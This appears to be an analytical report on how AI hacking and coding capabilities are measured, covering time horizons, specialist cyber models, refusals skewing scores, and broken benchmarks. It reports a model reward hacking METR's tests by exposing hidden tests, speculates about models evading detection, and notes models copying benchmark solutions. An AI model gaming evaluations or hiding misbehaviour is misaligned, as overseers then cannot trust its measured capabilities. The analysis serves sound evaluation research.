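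At the February rate, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost five doublings, or about 23 months. Yet by May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it came out, but even if another model had managed an hour, reaching eight hours would have taken 14 months at the February rate.

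The measurements are least reliable for the most capable models, where they matter most. Those six long tasks have few human timings, and AISI can't measure the limit of a model that never fails on the hardest tasks. Without the token cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, but the cap also means that AISI measures its trend with far less elicitation than a determined attacker could use. The estimate before Mythos Preview was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but it was not a good forecast of the next model.

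David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm already considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin's AI agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Optimizing directly for the tests may have saturated them without revealing much about real attacks. Slater said the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

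### Should anyone have been surprised?

Meserole (2026), director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a US House subcommittee in June that models like Mythos followed a longstanding trend and "should not have come as a surprise". In *The AI Security Landscape*, he pointed to an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. Leading models scored around 80 per cent at the start of the year, and Anthropic reported 93 per cent for Mythos. He also listed earlier cases of AI finding software flaws. Researchers at Berkeley had found 15 unknown vulnerabilities with the models of spring 2025, and a Google system had found about 20 that summer.

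Epoch can still be right about a jump even if all of this is true. Meserole's evidence is about coding and finding flaws, where progress was steady, while Epoch's index mostly measures exploiting them. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the SWE-bench score rose by around 13 points, while Firefox exploits went from 2 to 181. The step calculation is one possible explanation for the mismatch. Going from 80 to 93 per cent cuts the failure rate by about two-thirds, and an exploit takes many steps that must all succeed. Steady improvement in the coding ability developers sell could therefore cause a sudden increase in dangerous hacking ability.

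Meserole argues persuasively that people who watched coding scores should have expected dangerous hacking skill. But those scores didn't show when it would arrive, and the main purpose of an early-warning system is to show that. A company that had planned its defences around the trend in Epoch's index would have expected a model like Mythos Preview in about November 2026. The Forum also represents developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, who would face more pressure for regulation if their models were unpredictable.

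### Removing the hacking and keeping the coding

Anthropic has tried to sell coding skill without the hacking skill that can come with it. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it disclosed that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities. It also reported that the model was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering.

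The attempt may have partly worked. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi, a blogger who reviews model releases, read Anthropic's documentation as showing that Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar to it in cyber. But when Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on twelve recent blockchain thefts, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could reproduce one particular attack. Anthropic hasn't explained the method or published results for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much hacking skill the effort removed, or whether it also reduced coding skill.

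Claude Opus 5, released in July, is more informative about how closely the skills are tied, even though Anthropic doesn't report a similar effort there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". The card compares it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, with safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
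|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the better evidence for Anthropic's original claim, because exploits multiplied in a second model that had no special cyber training. The remaining difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that coding skill and exploiting skill are only loosely linked. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70 per cent on CursorBench, a coding test, and Fable 5 scored 70.5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so two models that are almost equal at finding flaws and at coding, on that test, can differ a good deal at exploiting flaws, which a coding score alone would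 not have shown.

The difference may matter less in an actual intrusion. AISI found that an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on its ranges and finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. Those networks contain reused passwords, configuration errors and outdated software, so an attacker can make substantial progress without writing a sophisticated browser exploit.

Anthropic now relies mainly on filters instead of removing the skill. In Opus 5, one automated check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. The company blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code isn't visible, because attackers do this more often than defenders. Fable 5 had also blocked searches for flaws in source code, but Anthropic now allows them for every customer because people who pay for a coding model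 need to find bugs in their own software.

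## OpenAI's cyber models: training for security work directly

Anthropic attributes its models' hacking skill to better coding. OpenAI has trained some of its models for security work on purpose, and since April 2026 it has offered vetted customers specialist "Cyber" versions of its general models. Each specialist shares most of its training with the general model it is built on (its base), so the difference between their scores should show roughly what the security training added. That difference is hard to interpret, mainly because OpenAI also trained the specialists to refuse fewer requests.

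At the end of 2025, OpenAI still explained its models' hacking skill much as Anthropic would. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) advertised a coding model for both software engineering and "defensive cybersecurity", and attributed its security gains to general improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported rising scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scores went from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

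### The first directly trained model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI hasn't released a version without the security training, so the nearest comparison is with GPT-5.2-Codex, but the other changes between the two models also affect the result.

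These scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which includes tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench: breaking into web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
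| OpenAI's simulated networks: scenarios solved | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The applications in CVE-Bench have real, known flaws, but OpenAI didn't tell the model what the flaws were or show it the source code. In OpenAI's simulated networks, the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack, and a scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

Scores hardly changed on the tests of finding flaws, which were closest to what OpenAI had trained for, and one fell slightly. The large gains were in long attacks on networks, which require planning and persistence as well as skill at finding flaws. General improvement could explain those gains, since the model also scored 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench, an ordinary test of command-line work. These scores show no clear effect of direct security training. However, Irregular ran the two models inside different software,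 so its comparison is rough. GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes gave up or asked for hints, and the testers had to tell it to continue.

GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating seems to have depended partly on a small improvement on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency. OpenAI wanted a model to pass on capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench and simulated networks before treating it as possibly High, and it wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent on CVE-Bench and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference is about three more successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI said only that it could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High.

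### From fewer refusals to more skill

Security professionals had complained more about the models refusing requests than about the models lacking ability. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in fixing a program or in attacking it. Measures that stop attackers can therefore stop defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading developers' models.

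OpenAI's first specialist model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, mostly addressed that complaint. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to be "cyber-permissive". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), it also offered reverse engineering of compiled programs, which the standard version didn't. Reverse engineering lets an analyst look for malware or flaws without the source code. OpenAI gave the model to the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test its capabilities and safeguards.

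GPT-5.5-Cyber came in two stages. OpenAI announced a limited preview on 7 May in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) and the full version on 22 June in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). The company explained in June that it had designed the preview mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals, and that the full version was also more capable. It supported this with three benchmarks:

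| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known vulnerability | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Search complex software for vulnerabilities and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that runs unauthorized code | 25.95% | 39.5% |

GPT-5.5-Cyber improved on GPT-5.5 by far the most on ExploitGym, the test most like an attack. If OpenAI used all 898 flaws in the set, GPT-5.5 exploited about 233 and GPT-5.5-Cyber about 355. The gain looks even larger as a share of the ceiling for this test, which Epoch AI estimated at about 65 per cent.

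### A refusal looks like a failure

On most benchmarks, a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that tries and fails. A specialist model that refuses less can therefore score higher even if it is no better at hacking.

A model trained for security work can refuse far less often than its base model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published for the launch of GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, reported how often several models complied with requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0 per cent of the requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber with 57.3 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the base model for GPT-5.6-Cyber, with 1.5 per cent. Turning off the filters around Sol, as OpenAI does for approved defenders, raised its rate only to 2.0 per cent, so the refusals came almost entirely from the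 model itself. One prompt asked for a Mac tool that decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies while avoiding the system's permission prompts. Of the models OpenAI showed, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure willingness, so the scores don't show how many of the exploits would work.

On an ordinary benchmark, the two things multiply:

Score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

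If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber were equally skilled and GPT-5.5-Cyber attempted every task, GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse about 4 per cent of the tasks on CyberGym, 10 per cent on SEC-bench Pro and 34 per cent on ExploitGym to produce the gaps in the table. OpenAI's June announcement gives no refusal rates for these tests. Rates of 4 or 10 per cent seem quite possible, so the gains on CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro are weak evidence of new skill. Refusing a third of ExploitGym would be a lot, but writing exploits is the kind of work that base models are most likely to refuse. The ranking of the three gains doesn't show whether GPT-5.5-Cyber is more skilled, because fewer refusals and training on exploits would both produce the biggest gain on the test that most resembles an attack.

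In June, OpenAI compared the full version only with GPT-5.5. It could have separated the two explanations by including the May preview, which was roughly GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. The difference between GPT-5.5 and the preview would have shown the effect of fewer refusals, and the difference between the preview and the full version would have shown the effect of added skill.

With its filters off, the base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Sol couldn't have led if it had refused most of those tasks, so it evidently refuses benchmark tasks less often than the requests it turned down 98 per cent of the time. This makes it more plausible that GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on the similar ExploitGym reflects skill rather than Sol's refusals. But the wording of a task can change whether a model refuses it, and OpenAI hasn't said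 how often Sol refused on either test.

Evaluators can also compare the models only on tasks that the base model attempts. OpenAI says it has made a similar comparison for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist version of GPT-6 Astra released in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". Results on another test, RemoteExploitBench, included refusals. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks while Astra refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). That result is useful to a customer choosing between the two products, but it does not show how much better GPT-6 Cyber is at hacking.

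Comparing two specialist models removes most of the effect of refusals, but the two have different base models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives ExploitGym scores of 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 48.5 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber. Astra, the general model, scored 42.4 per cent when it came out, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If OpenAI ran all three under the same conditions, moving from the older specialist to the newer general model added about 10 points, and specializing added about 6 more. A regulator who watched only the specialists would have missed that the next general model could overtake them.

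### Narrow skill or familiarity with the test

GPT-5.6-Cyber's results were mixed even on OpenAI's own tests. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an exercise in which OpenAI gave each model the current release of an open-source program and asked for exploits of new flaws with the greatest possible impact. OpenAI graded the exercise on the severity of the findings, the accuracy of the model's severity ratings, and the quality of its written explanation.

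In another internal test, OpenAI told the models to look for vulnerabilities in a program with at least one known flaw, demonstrate what they found and write a report. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, and OpenAI attributed this to its shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, Sol did better with the standard limit of 300 turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result) and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. The Next Web concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at "the narrow offensive task" but not uniformly better at the work around it.

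OpenAI similarly wrote in its summary that the model had improved "on some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for", but not enough to reach the company's Critical threshold. The base model was already rated High, so the specialized model received the same rating.

The gains could be narrow domain gain (D), such as a better grasp of how to exploit certain kinds of memory error, or test-specific gain (T), such as familiarity with how these exercises are set up. The conflicting results on ExploitGym and ExploitBench are the most informative, because both benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Training that improved exploit-writing in general should have helped on both. But ExploitBench covers only V8, leaves more of the target's defences on and gives the model less information about the flaw, so a real skill that works on easier targets might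 not work there.

OpenAI ran each model at its highest public reasoning setting, where GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer and use more tokens than Sol. Some of its lead on ExploitGym might come from that extra reasoning. On ExploitBench, longer reasoning could be a handicap when the turns run out, which would fit with the narrower gap at 600 turns. Comparing the models at several equal token budgets would show how much of each result comes from the difference in token use.

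To tell D from T, evaluators could test the same skill in a different format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for general knowledge when they rewrote questions in another format and found that the newer models' advantage depended on the format. Evaluators could similarly present ExploitGym's flaws with different instructions and tools and see whether the specialist keeps its lead. If the lead disappears, it was mostly T. They could then keep the format and change the software, moving step by step from programs like those in the training data to unfamiliar ones. If the skill is narrow, performance should fall gradually as the programs become less familiar.

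Tests that the developer doesn't own would make the answer more convincing, and they can show large differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long, multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports averages of 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 per cent for Astra. Those are general models, but giving the same private test to a base model and its specialist version, with refusals and budgets equalized, would come close to measuring what security training adds.

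In August OpenAI said it would later publish a system card with more test results for GPT-5.6-Cyber. No separate card seems to have appeared by 5 November, when OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the model's successor, which had its own card. So for almost three months, customers used GPT-5.6-Cyber while outsiders had little more than the launch announcement to judge it by.

### The same score as advertisement and warning

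On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges as both a product benchmark and a safety test. Its launch page listed a score of 77.6 per cent, up from 67.4 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, in a table with coding and office-work benchmarks. Capture-the-flag was also one of the three tests behind the High rating in the system card, but there OpenAI wrote that the new model "matches" the old one.

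Both statements may be right. For the card, OpenAI used professional-level challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The launch page doesn't give the number of attempts, but if its figure is an average over single attempts, the model could have become more reliable without solving harder challenges. A customer who pays for every attempt cares about reliability, while an evaluator may care more about the best a model can do, since an attacker can keep trying.

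Refusals also count differently depending on the purpose. A customer sees a refusal as a failure, but OpenAI explains in the biology part of the same card that it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so that they don't hide a dangerous skill. This is a sensible precaution when a model refuses a few per cent of the questions. But in the August test of advanced requests, it would give Sol a score near 100 per cent even though Sol almost never did the work. Evaluators of security tasks need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which a company already has if it sells one.

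OpenAI has used outside risk tests in its marketing too. Its product page for its security models advertises that GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI built the simulation to find out how dangerous models were becoming. Astra's launch figures also included a perfect score on ExploitBench, which is good advertising but means the test can no longer measure further increases in danger.

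Competition adds to the pressure to publish such figures. Google and Anthropic are pursuing the same customers, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Customers give a company a reason to test thoroughly, but the company chooses which results to feature and doesn't have to keep its measurements consistent between launches.

OpenAI's ExploitGym scores are hard to compare over time. In June, OpenAI reported 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August it said that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on the same benchmark, but in November it reported 32.1 per cent for that model. By then OpenAI had moved the benchmark to a new internal version with stronger isolation and stricter monitoring for misbehaviour. The apparent decline almost certainly comes from the change in the test, and a plot of the published scores would wrongly suggest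 that the danger was falling.

Specialist training can also undercut a safety argument about the base model. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI defended broad access partly on the grounds that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that this gave defenders time to prepare. It then trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to develop chains of exploits, an area where the base model was weaker. OpenAI restricts who can use the specialist model, but the result shows that some further training can make a model better at exploitation.

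### What customers find in real software

OpenAI and its customers can reply that the flaws the models find in software people use matter more than benchmark scores. A model can't have memorized an unreported flaw, or found it through practice with a test's format. The software's maker also has its own reasons to check whether the flaw is real.

Before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI used it on V8. The model found that V8's compiler could skip a safety check when converting a value to an integer, which turned an undefined value into an enormous number. If a program used that number to look up an item in a list, an attacker could read or overwrite memory beyond the end of the list. The model found a second flaw that let an attacker escape the sandbox V8 uses to contain this kind of damage. Google rated the first flaw as high severity and fixed it. ExploitBench also uses V8, and the model had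 not beaten its base model on that benchmark, so the score alone was a poor guide to what it could do with more time and expert users.

GPT-6 Cyber has a longer record. It found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, pointed out that several generations of leading models had already helped harden the browser. Those earlier searches are a control, since the new model found what they had missed. The control is rough because new code brings new flaws, and the older models might have found some of the 81 with a bigger budget.

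In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, including 588 that were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 with the same testing system. This is close to the matched comparison that the benchmarks lack, and it covers important software. But the two models differ in generation, specialist training and willingness to do this work, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the increase. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per working exploit.

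Customers' reports are harder to evaluate, because OpenAI chose which customers to quote and customers have little reason to publicize long searches that found nothing. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. That suggests a real advance, but he didn't say whether Sol could have done the work too. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, reported that one of OpenAI's specialist models found two unknown flaws in power-plant software after Dragos "told it almost nothing". The test took place in Dragos's own laboratory, so it was at least done outside OpenAI.

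These findings show better than any benchmark score that the models have real hacking ability. They are less useful for measuring how fast that ability is growing, because companies rarely report how many attempts failed, how much the experts helped or what the previous model would have found for the same money. They also come late. OpenAI could study V8 with GPT-5.6-Cyber only after training had finished. By the time a model can chain two unknown flaws in a browser engine, an attacker with the same access could do so too.

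## Coding benchmarks and METR's time horizon: the main product as a risk measure

Ordinary programming is a far larger market than specialist security work, and it is where AI developers compete hardest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 70 per cent of software developers used AI daily in 2026. At the company studied in the paper, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

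Coding ability is also a warning sign for several other skills. A model that can write and debug software for hours has to plan, use tools, and notice and recover from its mistakes, the same abilities it would need to act unsupervised for long periods. Hacking and AI research also consist largely of programming. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore looks at coding when it judges whether a model could automate AI research or copy itself and keep running outside human control. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could manage coding tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. A customer could use the same figure to decide how much work to give the model.

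### How METR measures a time horizon

That figure is a time horizon, the same kind of measure that AISI uses for hacking. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first has contractors with about five years' experience attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that a few very slow attempts don't distort much. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

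Next, METR's engineers adjust the tools around the model using a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Software grades the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

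Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of h when b is 1.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person. Its chance of success varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors came to each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire, and someone who already knew the code might need much less.

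The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and this trend is more reliable than any one model's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

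Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the straight-line trend could mistake rapid growth in the horizon over the easier range for an acceleration in progress.

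### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its usual set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

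The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the first estimate. Sol could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work by the last one.

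An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different horizons. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving 40 honestly, cheating on 50 and failing 10. If p is the success rate and b is 1, the curve gives a horizon of 16 × p / (1 − p) hours. Counting the cheating runs as failures makes p 40 per cent and the horizon 10.7 hours. Discarding them leaves 40 successes in 50 runs, which makes p 80 per cent and the horizon 64 hours. Counting them as successes makes p 90 per cent and the horizon 144 hours.

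How to score runs in which the model cheats depends on why it cheats. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and overstates its ability, but if it cheats on tasks it could have solved, counting those runs as failures understates its ability. Rerunning the same tasks with the loopholes closed would help show which is happening.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher estimates are unreliable. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even for the lowest estimate, the upper bound of the interval is eight times the lower bound.

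METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That may well be right, but a trend is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it, as Claude Mythos Preview had done in hacking two months earlier. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

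Training on automatically graded tasks is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the cheating. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever gets past the grader, including tricks that exploit its flaws. METR names the model's own tendencies, the prompts in the test software and the wording of the tasks as influences, but does not trace the cheating to any part of Sol's training. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that can be exploited and one with a secure grader, and comparing how often they cheat on new tests.

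METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and the company had shared them. It would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. If a model cheated without getting caught, evaluators would also get a single time horizon and have no reason to doubt it.

### Two benchmarks wear out

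Coding benchmarks have a different weakness, in that developers all want to score well on the same public problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the decline of SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, which contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024, and developers soon routinely reported their scores on it in product launches. OpenAI also used progress in autonomous software engineering to track risk under its Preparedness Framework.

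By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. For instance, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

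If those 82 faulty problems were truly impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6 per cent. Anthropic reported 93 per cent for Mythos, so it must have solved at least 47 of them. It may have guessed what the maintainers would have done or memorised the published fixes. Either way, the gain from 80 to 93 per cent is weaker evidence of coding ability than it seems. This weakens the argument that anyone watching SWE-bench should have expected the model's hacking skill.

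OpenAI also found direct signs that models remembered some of the problems. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so they had seen at least some of this material in training. Since the problems come from public code that many companies train on, this could happen without anyone intending it. Remembered answers raise scores while bad tests lower them, and the audit doesn't show how many points this exposure added.

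OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* had introduced the benchmark in September 2025 as harder and more resistant to contamination. Its problems were longer and more varied than its predecessor's, and the leading models scored much lower. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public problems then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

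OpenAI audited this benchmark too. Automated screening flagged 286 problems for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15 to 24 per cent.

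The engineers considered 9.4 per cent of the problems broken mainly because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass, which makes them too easy. That leaves about a quarter of the problems with faults that should usually stop a model from passing, yet the best models failed only a fifth of all the problems. One way models can pass faulty problems is by copying the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

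Much of the 57-point rise could still be real improvement, but the benchmark can't show how much. OpenAI acknowledges that such faults can distort safety decisions as well as research priorities. Commercial use quickly ended these tests' usefulness, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to pay for two large audits. In a little-used risk test, similar faults might remain for years.

### What happens to the code

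Field studies avoid these problems by measuring what developers produce with AI at work. In one, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review before they join the main program) per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

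That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels raises output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise be. Two other methods gave average increases of about 14 and 18 per cent over the whole period, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

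Developers chose when to start using AI, and conditions at the company were unusually favourable, with no limit on spending for AI tools. Pull requests were also the official target, which risked making the count a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law). The researchers found little sign of gaming, since the typical pull request grew larger and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise. But more work fell to reviewers, whose load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

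The researchers also couldn't determine what each new model had added. When they tested a fake release date in August 2025, they found a jump as large as those at the real releases. The company's records didn't show which model each developer was using, and AI use across the company rose steeply at the same time as the releases, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use.

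In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Across four large app stores, new apps became more common, but total app use did not increase.

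The commit and release figures cover slightly different tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. Without these agents, the rise in commits is 140 per cent, still far above the 30 per cent rise in releases. The study is observational, covers mostly public code and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

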